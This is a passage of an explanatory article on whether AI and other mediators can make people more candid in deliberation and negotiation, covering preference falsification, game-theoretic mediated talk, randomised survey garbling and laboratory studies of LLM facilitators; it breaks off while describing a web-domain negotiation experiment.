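# Can AI mediation make people more candid in deliberation, and with what risks?

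## Why people hold back in deliberation and what an AI mediator does

In AI mediation of group discussion, an AI system collects, passes on, combines or guides what participants say. Most such mediators run on a large language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can read, write and converse. Researchers have tried them in workplace meetings, political discussions and simulated business decisions. They appeal partly because people who keep things from one another might speak more frankly to a machine, or to each other through one, though this depends a good deal on why they were holding back.

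Suppose four colleagues must choose a new team leader. Three are senior and want the candidate with the long, safe record. The fourth, a junior, thinks a less proven candidate would achieve more, but knows the seniors will decide the junior's bonus. The junior can argue for the other candidate, stay silent, or praise the seniors' choice. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put volunteers in nearly this position in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*.

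Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons before a group forms a judgement or decides. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) distinguishes it from adding up preferences because people reflect, justify themselves to one another and sometimes change what they want. The junior's silence would matter little if the four only voted, since the three seniors would win anyway, but in deliberation it deprives the group of a reason that might have persuaded them.

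Candor is saying what one believes, knows or wants despite having a reason to hide it, so talking freely with nothing to fear does not count. It includes disclosure, sincerity and voiced dissent. Disclosure is revealing information about oneself, including what one knows, that one could have withheld. Sincerity is reporting what one really believes or knows. Voiced dissent is disagreement that reaches the group.

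Disclosure, sincerity and dissent can easily occur without one another. The junior member of a hiring panel might talk openly about past jobs and career worries but still praise a candidate they don't favor, which is disclosure without sincerity. Or they might sincerely tell an AI in private that the senior members are making a mistake, and the group might never learn of it. A devil's advocate, someone the group appoints to object, supplies dissent that may be wholly insincere. So an experiment that finds an increase in one of the three has not shown an increase in the others.

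### Reasons for keeping quiet

The mildest reason is fear of judgement. Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* that people struggle to give colleagues feedback because they fear harming the relationship or foresee the other person's discomfort. They cite work by Abi-Esber and colleagues in which only 2.6% of people offered constructive feedback about a blemish. People also underestimate how much the other person would value the remark, so some of that reticence may not come from fear. An AI that makes it safer to speak does little for people who hold back because they see no point in speaking.

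People in surveys and interviews tend to give answers that make them look good to whoever is listening, because they want to be well thought of. This social desirability bias is awkward for researchers because it changes what people say without necessarily making them say less.

Fear of retaliation is stronger and more concrete. The junior's pay is at stake, and a friendly discussion doesn't change who sets it. Psychological safety is a person's sense that speaking up in the group won't lead to punishment. Without it, people often resort to what Lee and colleagues call compliance, agreeing outwardly to avoid repercussions or earn rewards while still disagreeing in private.

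In a negotiation, the danger is that the other side may use what it learns. Steinel and De Dreu (2004), in *Social Motives and Strategic Misrepresentation in Social Decision Making*, had participants pass information about payoffs to a decision maker whose choice would affect them both. Participants gave less accurate and more false information when the decision maker was competitive rather than cooperative. The effect was larger among prosocial participants than among selfish ones, so it is hard to attribute to bad character. Toma and Butera (2009), in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, similarly found that competition led members of three-person groups to withhold facts that only they held, while the difference for facts that everyone already had was not significant. In their second experiment, mistrust helped predict this withholding.

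Withholding information and lying are separate choices, which is why *The good, the bad and the ugly thing to do when sharing information* (Steinel, Utz and Koning, 2010) studies revealing, concealing and lying side by side. A mediator might reduce one without reducing the other. The paper treats information sharing as a conflict of mixed motives, because the group gains when members pool what they know, but a member may gain by holding back.

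People also fall silent when nothing tangible is at stake. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) starts from Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which participants often went along with a unanimous majority that was plainly wrong. They conformed much less when even one other person dissented. The pressure to conform grows as the majority rises to about three people and then levels off, which is why Lee and colleagues had three seniors disagree with one junior.

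The economist Timur Kuran gave the public side of all this a name, preference falsification: misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. In Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, a person's private preference is the position that person would take in a secret ballot, and the public preference is the one the person declares. Place positions on a scale from 0 to 1 and write x for the private preference and y for the public one. Leaving aside the political outcome itself, the person's payoff is

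V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is the reputational benefit of being known to hold y, and it rises with the share of others who publicly back the same side. N is the satisfaction of integrity, and it falls as y moves away from x. If the seniors' position is 0 and the junior's real view is 1, the junior will side with the seniors when the gain in standing, R(0) − R(1), exceeds the loss of integrity. Kuran built the model for revolutions, where one citizen's declaration has almost no effect on the outcome, and he leaves that effect out. In a committee of four, one member's declaration can affect the outcome, which gives the junior an additional motive to speak.

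Falsification goes further than self-censorship, since it can mean arguing for the side one opposes. In a 2020 episode of the podcast Hidden Brain, *A Conspiracy of Silence*, Kuran recalled a university department under pressure to hire more women. In private conversations, members worried that limiting the search to women would lower the department's quality. When they met to decide, nobody raised this concern, so the group never examined it.

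Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence describes how such silence leads to more silence. According to AURA Lab's *Spiral of Silence*, she began with the 1965 West German election, in which the two main parties stayed level in voting intentions while expectations about who would win swung sharply. She attributed the difference to people's shifting sense of the climate of opinion. The same thing happens on a small scale in a staff meeting when people who feel outnumbered nod along and take each other's silence for assent, so that a plan many of them doubt appears to have everyone's support. Kuran made a related point to Yascha Mounk in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, saying that there is safety in numbers but the first critic cannot know whether a second will follow. If that uncertainty is the obstacle, an accurate count of private views might reduce it without anyone having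 to risk speaking first.

### Four roles for an AI mediator

An AI can interview each person privately. Houtti and colleagues built an agent called Emily that did this after team meetings, asking each member how the meeting had gone and whether anyone had been shut out. Without an audience, people should be less afraid of judgement and feel less pressure to agree with the majority. A private interview eases the fear of retaliation only if the boss never sees the record. The equivalent in negotiation is caucus mediation, in which the mediator hears each party privately and the parties do not talk to each other. To protect them from exploitation, the mediator must also practise obfuscation, which means withholding or blurring what one party said so that the other cannot infer it exactly.

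A relay rewords one person's private message and posts it to the group without naming that person. Emily did something similar, passing feedback to its recipient or the whole team without the sender's name, once the sender had approved it. The main purpose is to protect people from retaliation. This protection is weak in small groups, because an unusual opinion identifies the person who holds it. If three senior members agree and an anonymous objection appears, everyone will know who wrote it. Removing names can also make people trust feedback less. When Houtti and colleagues tried their agent with ten people at a small consulting firm, users were sceptical partly because they could not judge the credibility of the person giving the feedback, and they used the agent mostly to reflect on their own behaviour.

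Some AI mediators take in everyone's written opinions and draft a statement that the group might endorse. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses one of these, the Habermas Machine, at length. Because people write their opinions separately, nobody has to contradict a colleague face to face, so there is less pressure to conform. The paper does not cover live moderation or how opinions are gathered. That is a reasonable way to divide the engineering, but it means that the mediator starts from whatever people chose to write. If a junior colleague deliberately misstates their opinion, even a fair group statement will represent the misstated version.

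The last role is facilitator, in which the mediator openly joins a live discussion to guide it. It can ask a quiet member for a view or raise a point that everyone has missed. After two, five and eight minutes, Vuk and colleagues' ArgumentBot compared the conversation with a list of arguments and raised one that was missing. In principle, this lets the AI act as Asch's lone dissenter, so no human has to disagree first. But everyone still sees who says what, so the junior's bonus is as much at risk as before. Being called on by name could make things worse for someone who chose to stay silent.

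### How to tell whether people were candid

The best evidence comes from experiments in which the researcher already knows the truth. Steinel and De Dreu knew the real payoffs, so they could tell which statements were false. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. They divided 30 facts among each group's members so that each member's share favoured the wrong city, a design psychologists call a hidden profile task. Groups with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as facilitator brought up about 2.9 more facts on average than groups with no facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of those without a facilitator.

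That is solid evidence about information sharing but weaker evidence about candor, because nobody in the experiment stood to lose anything by mentioning a city's humidity. Groups in such tasks often fail because members put in little effort or end up discussing what everyone already knows. Toma and Butera added competition, which gives people a reason to conceal what they know. Combining planted facts with such a reason makes a much better test of candor.

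People's real opinions can't be checked against a correct answer, so the closest substitute is to compare what they say in private with what they say in front of the group. This uses Kuran's secret ballot as a measurement. A gap between the two answers is informative but ambiguous, because someone who privately backs one candidate before the meeting and publicly backs another during it may have given in to pressure or may have heard a good argument. Asking again in private afterwards helps to show which happened. The method depends on people believing that their private answers are private. An employee who suspects that management reads the survey will give the same safe answer in private as in the meeting.

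Human or automated coders can also rate transcripts for how personal, specific or varied the contributions are. This works for any conversation, but coders see only the text, so a fluent lie may score as well as an honest admission. Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to candor. In Vuk and colleagues' first study, groups with ArgumentBot voiced an average of 16.2 distinct arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. Participants may have voiced thoughts they had been holding back, but they may equally have picked up ideas the bot had just suggested.

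Self-report is the easiest measure to collect, and for some things, such as the feeling of psychological safety, it is the only one, because only the person has access to the feeling. But it is a poor check on honesty, because people who have a reason to hide an opinion usually have the same reason to deny hiding it.

Many studies measure how much people wrote, whether they agreed, or how they liked the process, which is easier than measuring candor but no substitute for it. In Alsobay and colleagues' study, groups shared more facts without sending significantly more messages, so message counts can miss a rise in disclosure. Conversely, juniors in Lee and colleagues' study typed somewhat more when an AI relayed their dissent but felt less safe than with no AI, although the increase in typing did not survive statistical correction.

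Agreement is an even worse guide to candor, because preference falsification produces it. If the spiral of silence holds, we would expect even a group full of doubters to appear unanimous. Participants' endorsement of an AI-drafted text is unreliable for the same reason. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) also says participants should be able to trace, contest and reshape how the system represents their contributions.

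Participants may even be more satisfied with a worse discussion. Enríquez and colleagues warn that users may prefer validation and agreement to being challenged and disagreeing productively. In Vuk and colleagues' second study, most of the groups with the bot rated their discussion as less representative than the control groups did, although they had aired more arguments. Alsobay and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how participants rated groups with and without a facilitator, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have shown that the groups with a facilitator raised more facts.

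Groups can share information and still decide badly, so the quality of the final decision is also a poor measure of candor. Of the groups with the AI facilitator, 23% chose the best city, compared with 31% of those without a facilitator, a difference well within chance. The facts had come out in discussion, but the groups did not use them. Toma and Butera's competitive groups also made worse decisions, more because they failed to use information that contradicted their first preferences than because they failed to share it.

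## Why a confidential mediator can draw out the truth: theory and laboratory tests

A negotiator may hide a weakness because the other side would exploit it, and a friendly mediator doesn't remove that reason. Economists have studied whether a mediator can change the consequences of being honest. In their experiments, players have secrets and some earn more by hiding the truth.

The theory starts with cheap talk, which means messages that commit nobody to anything. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) explain in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such messages do not affect payoffs directly but can link decisions to information. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. In this model, someone who knows the facts advises someone who must decide, and the two want somewhat different things.

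Suppose a department head knows how much money a project needs and always wants slightly more than the finance office would grant if it knew too. An exact figure is not credible, because the head would pad it. "A small sum" or "a large sum" may still be credible, because calling a small project large would bring in more than even the head wants. As the two sides' interests move apart, the credible categories become coarser, until the head's messages convey nothing. Minozzi and Woon (2025) note in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* that experiments broadly support the prediction that closer interests make messages more informative.

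### A message that may get lost

Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook *Game Theory* has an example in which a less reliable channel improves communication. As retold in *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2024), a sender can release a messenger pigeon or keep it at home. One type of sender wants the receiver to recognise them, and the other wants to stay hidden. If pigeons always arrive, the receiver can identify the second type when no pigeon comes. That type therefore releases a pigeon too, and the receiver learns nothing. If half the pigeons get lost, a missing pigeon is ambiguous, so the sender who wants to stay hidden can signal honestly by keeping the pigeon at home and still have deniability.

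A mediator can deliberately stop some messages from getting through, as bad weather does with carrier pigeons. *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2019) tested this idea in an experiment. There were two equally common types of sender, and the receiver could bet on either type or play safe. A sender who wanted to hide their type earned 10 points if the receiver bet on it correctly, 80 if the receiver bet on the other type, and 130 if the receiver played safe.

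Without a mediator, honesty would earn this sender 10 and a lie would earn 80. So everyone claims to be the other type, and the receiver learns nothing and chooses the safe option. The mediator in the experiment followed a fixed rule. It passed on "I am the hidden type" unchanged, but half the time it replaced the opposite message with "I am the hidden type".

A receiver who gets the message "hidden type" now faces a one in three chance that the sender is really the other type. Playing safe earns the receiver about 93 points on average and betting on the hidden type earns 80, so the receiver plays safe. A hidden-type sender who tells the truth therefore gets 130. If that sender lied, the lie would reach the receiver unchanged half the time and earn the sender 80. The other half of the time the sender would get 130, for an average of 105. The sender now does better by telling the truth, even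 though the mediator has checked nothing and had no information of its own.

The players were 456 students in Hong Kong, who kept the same role for 60 rounds with changing partners. In the last ten rounds, senders who preferred to stay hidden reported their type honestly 75% of the time through the mediator and 12% of the time when talking directly. In the first ten rounds, the figures were 79% and 39%. So some of the mediator's effect was to keep honesty from declining as people learned its disadvantages. Members of a committee that meets once might be more honest than the students who talked directly in the last ten rounds, and a mediator would then help less.

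Roughly 20% of players never seemed to adjust to the mediator and behaved as if they thought messages went through unchanged. Receivers sometimes bet on the hidden type after a "hidden type" message, which no belief about the senders could justify. *Mediated talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2023), the published version of the study, reports that mediation improved information sharing only when the language players used fitted the mediation rule. This is a practical concern for anyone designing such a system, because people can fail to respond to a rule even when it is mathematically correct.

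### Mediating between the strong and the weak

In the pigeon game only one side has a secret, and nobody can walk away. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) analysed a dispute in which both sides have secrets and either can start a fight. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) simplified that model and had people play it.

Two players want a resource worth 1. Each is strong with probability q and weak otherwise, and knows only their own strength. They can agree on how to divide the resource or fight over it, which shrinks it to θ. If they fight, players of equal strength each get half of what remains, while a strong player facing a weak one gets all of it. The model was meant for wars, but it also fits lawsuits reasonably well, with the quality of each side's evidence as its strength and legal fees as the loss.

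If θ is 0.7 and q is 0.5, a weak player can never get more than 0.35 by fighting, so they will always accept an even split. A strong player who doesn't know whether the opponent is strong expects 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.525 from a fight, so they will reject 0.5. Proposing an even split to everyone therefore fails, and the mediator needs to know who is strong.

Suppose the mediator privately asks each player whether they are strong or weak, and reveals the answers only through its proposals. If both say they are weak, it proposes an even split. If one says strong and the other weak, it proposes 0.7 for the strong player and 0.3 for the weak one, because a strong player who knows the opponent is weak will accept nothing less than the 0.7 that fighting would bring. If the mediator always proposed an even split when both claimed to be strong, every weak player would claim strength.

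An honest weak player gets 0.5 against a weak opponent and 0.3 against a strong one. The two are equally likely, so honesty is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40 on average. A weak player who claims to be strong gets 0.7 from a weak opponent. Against a strong opponent, the liar gets 0.5 if the mediator proposes a split and nothing if the mediator refuses and they fight. If the mediator proposes a split to a share x of the pairs who both claim strength, lying is worth 0.35 + 0.25x. Honesty is worth at least as much only when x is 0.2 or less, so the mediator must refuse to help at least 80% of these pairs. They make up a quarter of all meetings, so at least 20% of meetings end in conflict.

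The mediator's threat to leave the players to fight works because it hurts liars more. A strong player who fights another strong player still gets 0.35, but a weak player who claimed to be strong gets nothing in that fight.

The mediator can improve on this through obfuscation, by proposing an even split instead of 0.7 and 0.3 in 37.5% of mixed cases. This reduces both the loss from admitting weakness and the gain from bluffing against a weak opponent. A weak player now expects 0.4375 whether they lie or tell the truth, even though the mediator refuses only half of the pairs who both claim strength. Conflict falls to half of a quarter, or 12.5%.

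| Pair, as the players report themselves | Share of meetings if all are honest | Rule without obfuscation | Rule with obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 25% | Even split | Even split |
| One strong, one weak | 50% | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.3 in 62.5% of cases, even split in 37.5% |
| Both strong | 25% | Even split in 20% of cases, refusal in 80% | Even split in 50% of cases, refusal in 50% |
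| Meetings ending in conflict | | 20% | 12.5% |

Mediation works here only if a strong player accepts an even split without knowing whether the opponent is strong or weak. When everyone is honest, a strong player offered that split faces a strong opponent with probability 4/7 and a weak one with probability 3/7. Fighting is then worth 4/7 × 0.35 + 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.5, the same as the split. If the player knew the opponent was weak, fighting would be worth 0.7 and they would fight. Two people talking directly cannot preserve this uncertainty, because a player who honestly admits weakness tells the opponent what the mediator would have left uncertain.

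Hörner and colleagues also compared this mediator with an arbitrator who can impose a settlement, and found that they prevent conflict equally well. With these numbers, an arbitrator would award a strong player 0.625 against a weak one, which the strong player would reject if free to fight for 0.7. The mediator gets the same average by proposing 0.7 most of the time and 0.5 the rest, and the strong player accepts either proposal.

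However, the mediator must be able to quit. Even when two strong players have told the truth and would both accept an even split, the mediator must walk out half the time, or weak players will pretend to be strong. Hörner and colleagues defend this as realistic, since mediators do sometimes abandon talks, but they accept that mediation may do no better than direct talk if the mediator cannot commit to leaving. A program with fixed rules can make that commitment more easily than a person. A conversational AI that always tries for one more compromise would be poorly suited to the job.

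### More honesty, but no more peace

Casella and colleagues tested the rule with 144 people, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College, in twelve sessions of 12 people each. Sessions lasted about 90 minutes, and participants earned $28 on average. The resource was worth 100 points but shrank to 70 if the players fought. On average, half the players were strong in six of the sessions and a third were strong in the other six.

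Each session began with ten practice rounds without messages. Participants then played 20 rounds in which opponents messaged each other directly before making demands, 20 rounds with a computer mediator, and 30 rounds in which a third participant mediated. Each person spent ten of those last 30 rounds as the mediator. Half the sessions had direct messaging before the computer mediator, and half had the reverse order. Partners and strengths changed every round. Players could claim to be strong or weak, or say nothing.

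The computer followed the optimal rule, which stayed on a screen where everyone could see it. Human mediators had no set rule. They earned 60 points for an accepted proposal, 20 for a rejected one and 40 for refusing to mediate, which gave them some reason to refuse when they expected a proposal to be rejected.

When a third of players are strong, the optimal rule needs no obfuscation. Weak opponents are more common, so bluffing is more tempting, and the computer has to refuse every pair in which both players claim strength and a quarter of pairs in which only one does. In theory, 77.8% of meetings should end peacefully, compared with 87.5% when half the players are strong. Running both versions let the experimenters see whether obfuscation itself caused problems.

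| | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players admitting weakness, half of players strong | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| Weak players admitting weakness, a third strong | 30% | 49% | 64% |
| Meetings ending in peace, half strong | 57% | 50% | 55% |
| Meetings ending in peace, a third strong | 49% | 40% | 46% |

Weak players admitted their weakness about twice as often to the computer mediator as to an opponent. Strong players mostly told the truth in every condition, more than 80% of the time when half the players were strong and more than 65% when a third were. But peace was no more common with the computer mediator than with direct talk, and it was about eight percentage points less common with a human mediator.

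The computer followed a public, fixed rule while the human mediators improvised, so the gap between them is not evidence that people trust machines more. When half the players were strong, human mediators walked out on only 36% of pairs who both claimed strength, where the optimal rule required 50%. This made bluffing safer with human mediators, which may partly explain why weaker players were less honest with them.

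Casella and colleagues give several reasons for the shortfall in peace. One is that the same rule supports many equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which no player gains by being the only one to change. In the best equilibrium, everyone is honest and accepts every proposal. In another, everyone is still honest, but strong players reject every even split because each expects other strong players to do the same. If strong opponents will reject the split anyway, a strong player's acceptance matters only against weak opponents, whom it is better off fighting. With half the players strong, the rate of peace then drops from 87.5% to about 56%.

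The second reason is that obfuscation is fragile. If everyone is honest, a strong player is exactly indifferent between accepting an even split and fighting, so any lying makes fighting the better choice. If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, some of the even splits that the mediator proposes to apparently strong pairs involve a weak bluffer, and fighting is worth about 0.503, compared with 0.5 from the split. The gain is trivial, but rational strong players would all take it, and once some of them reject the split, the others have more reason to. In the laboratory, sincere strong players rejected more than a third of the even splits they were offered. That is fewer than the theory implies once people lie, but enough to cancel the benefit of greater honesty. Lying also caused conflict directly, because when a weak player claimed strength, the computer was more likely to receive two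 claims of strength and refuse to propose a split.

Obfuscation cannot be the whole explanation, because peace also fell well short when a third of players were strong and the rule involved no obfuscation. In that case, many strong players misreported their strength, received a poor proposal and rejected it. They lost nothing by doing so, because a strong player gets 70 points against a weak one whether they settle or fight. The paper suggests that some people may have preferred to start the conflict themselves rather than have a computer impose it.

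The third reason is that small mistakes barely reduced most players' own earnings but made peace less likely, because the optimal rule has no tolerance for them. When half the players were strong, 93% of strong players and 64% of weak ones lost less than 5% of their possible earnings by failing to choose the best response to how others played. Their choices were clearly not random.

The paper's suggested remedy is a rule with some slack in it, which need not add much conflict, given the numbers above. If the mediator proposes an even split to 25% of mixed pairs and to 40% of pairs who both claim strength, 15% of meetings end in conflict when everyone is honest, instead of 12.5%. An even split is then worth more to a strong player than fighting until about a third of weak players lie, provided strong players are honest and accept. Weak players are still indifferent between honesty and bluffing,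 so a careful designer would refuse slightly more often. The experiment did not test this version, and it would not rule out the bad equilibrium in which strong players reject because they expect one another to. Still, a mediator for real people should probably use something like it rather than the theoretical optimum.

Real disputants may also be more cautious than the theory assumes. A strong player who dislikes risk has an extra reason to accept the even split, so obfuscation could still work even if some players lie. Casella and colleagues looked for risk aversion in how the same people played other parts of the experiment and found no convincing evidence of it. But the stakes were a few dollars, and people may feel differently about risk when they face a trial or a strike.

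### Secrets that a mediator cannot draw out

A country's secret strength affects what its opponent would get by fighting, while other secrets matter only to the country that has them. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) shows that a mediator adds nothing when the secret is how much a country would suffer in a war, which matters only to that country.

In their example, everyone knows that country 1 would win a war with probability p, and that the war would cost it 0.1. Country 2's cost is either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only country 2 knows which. Country 1 makes a single demand. It can ask for p + 0.1, which country 2 will accept in either case, or for p + 0.5, which country 2 will accept only if war would cost it 0.5. The larger demand is worth p + 0.2 to country 1 on average, compared with p + 0.1 for the smaller one, so country 1 makes the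 larger demand and runs a 50% risk of war.

If the mediator passes on what country 2 says, a high-cost country 2 gains 0.4 by claiming a low cost, because country 1 then makes the cautious demand instead of the bold one. So country 2 lies to the mediator for the same reason it would lie to country 1. If the mediator keeps the answer secret, country 2 has no reason to lie, but country 1 learns nothing and still makes the bold demand.

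A mediator who blurs the answer does better in the game about strength. But Fey and Ramsay proved that in a broad class of bargaining games, where either side can always reject a settlement and fight, the parties can reach by direct talk any equilibrium outcome that a mediator could bring about. If the mediator would have randomised, the parties can do it themselves. Each names a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and keep the part after the decimal point. Neither can bias the result as long as the other chooses at random.

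The direct version still works because learning the other side's cost does not change what I would get from a war. If I was willing to accept a settlement before I knew that cost, I am still willing afterwards. In the game about strength, a strong player who learns that the opponent is weak has a new reason to fight, so it helps to keep that player uncertain. Fey and Ramsay point to a similar result for sealed-bid sales between one buyer and one seller, so haggling over a price may be closer to their model than to Hörner, Morelli and Squintani's.

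Fey and Ramsay's theorem concerns what can happen in equilibrium, so it does not show that people will find the good outcome on their own. In the proof, both countries go to war if either departs from an agreed script, and real negotiators might well need a third party to arrive at one. But when Fey and Ramsay reanalysed a data set of 688 interstate disputes, mediators who only carried information between the parties, and had no source of their own, made no significant difference to whether a dispute ended. Mediators with independent knowledge can tell the parties things they could not learn from each other. In the India-Pakistan crisis of 1990, for example, the American envoy Robert Gates shared US intelligence and war-game results with both governments.

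### From strength to opinions

An opinion in a meeting is rarely a bargaining asset in this sense. The junior member of the hiring committee is worried about a bonus rather than a tougher demand from the seniors. The game about strength does not directly apply to discussions, because its mediator deters lies by threatening a fight that hurts liars more, and discussions involve no such fight.

Blurring can still help, and survey researchers have used it for decades. As Blume and colleagues recount in their 2024 overview, Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 that people answering a sensitive question first roll a die in private. On a roll of one to four they say whether they have an embarrassing trait, and on a five or six they say whether they lack it. A "yes" then proves little about any one person, but a researcher who knows the odds can estimate how common the trait is.

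The same logic applies to the junior. Suppose that dissenters and supporters are equally common among juniors, that a junior loses 4 units of standing if the boss is certain of their dissent, and that the discomfort of lying is as bad as losing 1 unit. A dissenter who answers the boss directly would lose 4 units by being honest, so they lie. If a mediator instead reverses a quarter of all answers at random before the boss sees them, an honest dissenter leaves the boss on average 62.5% sure of the dissent, and a dissenter who lies leaves the boss 37.5% sure. Honesty then loses the dissenter 1 more unit of standing than lying does, which equals the discomfort of lying, so with slightly more noise the dissenter prefers honesty. The noise reduces the loss from honesty because a dissenting answer reaches the boss less often and the boss reads less into it when it does.

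But the discomfort of lying is essential, because in the example it is the junior's only reason to tell the truth. It corresponds to integrity in Kuran's model. A junior who felt no discomfort and cared only about looking loyal would lie however much noise the mediator added. In *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, Corrao and Dai (2023) proved more generally that when a speaker's payoff depends only on how the listener responds, any beliefs a mediator can produce in the listener must be uncorrelated with that payoff. If the junior always gains from appearing more loyal, this condition holds only when the boss learns nothing.

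Committee members usually care about more than appearances. The junior thinks the other candidate would be better for the team, and so has a second reason to be honest if private dissent might change the decision. A mediator whose reports visibly affect what the group considers may therefore get more candor than one that only protects people. A mediator can also make honesty less risky by asking when less depends on the answer, for instance after the parties have struck a deal.

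Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, point out that Warner's die in theory gives no protection to people who fear retaliation, because they can ignore the roll and give the safe answer. Chassang and Zehnder favour what they call hard garbling, in which the survey itself changes some answers after people have given them. Hard garbling outperformed direct questions in their laboratory experiments, although the die also worked better than the theory predicted.

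A field trial tested the method on workers at two garment factories in Bangladesh in autumn 2021. According to its registration, *Survey Design for Sensitive Information in Organizations*, interviewers asked by phone about threats, physical harassment and sexual harassment by managers. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a manager could not be sure that any complaint was real. Reporting of sexual harassment rose by 271% from 1.8%, and reporting of threats, which workers were already more willing to mention, rose by 45% from 9.9%. These workers had jobs to lose, so the result is more relevant to the junior than experiments on students who were paid a few dollars.

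The factories also had enough workers for researchers to subtract the expected number of false complaints from the total, which isn't possible with a committee of four. If a mediator had a 25% chance of reversing each member's answer, there would be a 68% chance of at least one apparent objection even if all four supported the same candidate. The seniors would soon learn to ignore objections.

Deliberation also depends on reasons, which are much harder to disguise than a yes or no. A mediator can randomly change "I object" to "I agree" and tell everyone how often it does so, but it cannot do the same to "the experienced candidate has lost three good people in two years" without dropping the argument or making one up. The laboratory games avoided this difficulty by limiting players to a few fixed messages. They also had a published rule that everyone could study in advance, and even then many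 players did not respond to it as the designers intended. If an AI mediator decides case by case what to soften or leave out, people have to trust a rule they have never seen, and it is hard to make that rule public while keeping them unsure about what others said.

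## Disclosing interests to an AI after a deal is struck

Myerson's unreliable messenger makes honesty safer by leaving the listener unsure. A mediator can also make honesty safer by relaying messages unchanged but asking for them at a better time. In 1985 Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, suggested that negotiators first strike a deal in the usual way, bluffing included, and only then ask a neutral outsider to improve it. He called the improved deal a post-settlement settlement.

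Once the parties have agreed, the outsider asks each of them separately what they want and keeps the answers from the other side. The outsider then drafts a second deal that should leave at least one party better off and neither worse off. If either party refuses it, the first deal stands.

Negotiators usually guard their bottom line, the worst terms they would accept, more closely than anything else. *Negotiation Analysis Supplement* (Raiffa, 2003) explains that once a first deal is struck, an outsider no longer needs to know it, because that deal serves as a bottom line for both sides. In a sample letter to prospective clients, Raiffa has a neutral analyst ask for "the truth but not necessarily the whole truth".

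### What a settled price does to a secret

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, give the example of a buyer who needs a web domain in time for a product launch. While the price is open, the buyer hides the deadline, because a seller who knew could hold out for more. Once they have settled on, say, $2,500, the deadline can no longer raise the price, so the buyer can mention it and ask for a quick transfer. The seller may also have been hiding their eagerness to sell. If both would like to close this week, they can agree to do so without either giving anything up.

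The example works because both sides want the same thing. Suppose instead that a transfer this week is worth $800 to the buyer but would cause the seller $200 worth of trouble. Together they could gain $600, but only if the buyer pays extra. An outsider who splits gains evenly would add $500 to the price, leaving each side $300 better off. A buyer who claims that speed is worth only $400 would pay just $300 extra and gain $500. The veto protects what the buyer won in the first deal, but it doesn't settle how the new gain is divided. So the buyer has a reason to admit to the deadline but play down how much it matters, and if the seller also exaggerates the trouble, the outsider may never propose a worthwhile trade. Raiffa called the fair division of such gains a "nagging question".

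Disclosing the secret can also threaten the first deal if that deal leaves terms open. When the parties have agreed on a price but no date, a seller who learns of the buyer's deadline can delay the transfer until the buyer offers more. The buyer therefore has good reason to tell the outsider rather than the seller, although a proposal to transfer by Friday still gives the seller a strong hint about the deadline, even if the buyer refuses it.

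Yang and Nyarko acknowledge the pessimistic view that a post-settlement settlement is just another negotiation, in which the parties have the same reasons to hide their interests. They cite research suggesting that a better fallback may not increase disclosure and may even reduce it, as well as Fey and Ramsay's proof that adding a mediator need not help. They respond that by this stage the parties have already gained whatever advantage secrecy gave them in negotiating the original deal.

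The clearest evidence on timing comes from an experiment without a mediator. Onderstal and Yang (2020), in *Cheap-talk Communication in Procurement*, put 160 students in China into groups of one buyer and three suppliers. The buyer wanted a project built in one of three places, and only the suppliers knew which place was best for the buyer. The suppliers competed in an auction in which the price fell until one of them remained. In some groups, all three suppliers could recommend a place before the auction, while in others only the winner could recommend one, after the auction.

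In one version, the best place for the buyer was also the cheapest for the suppliers. Suppose the two most efficient suppliers could build there for 20 and 30 points. The auction price falls until the second supplier drops out at 30, so the winner earns 10. At the worst place, costs could be three times as high, 60 and 90, and the winner would earn 30. Before the auction, suppliers therefore do better if the buyer chooses a bad place. Once the auction has fixed the price at 30, the winner earns most by building where costs are lowest, so it gains by directing the buyer to the best place.

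Suppliers who gave their advice after winning the auction recommended the best place 94% of the time. Those who gave it before the auction did so 42% of the time, which was statistically no better than guessing. Buyers earned about 218 points per round when the advice came after the auction and 158 when it came before.

In the other version, the buyer's best place was the most expensive for the suppliers, so the winner saved money by sending the buyer elsewhere. Only 28% of winners recommended the best place, compared with 36% of suppliers advising before the auction. Fixing the price removed one reason to lie but was not enough to make people honest. They told the truth when they also gained from being believed. The buyer with a deadline does gain from this, but a seller who knows that spammers once used the domain does not, and will probably keep quiet both before and after the sale.

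### A three-minute interview about a web domain

Yang and Nyarko tested the procedure in January 2026 with 344 US adults, recruited online and paired to bargain by text chat. One person in each pair played a geography teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake, and the other played a small business owner who wanted it. Each participant earned $3, plus up to $3 more depending on how good the final deal was for them.

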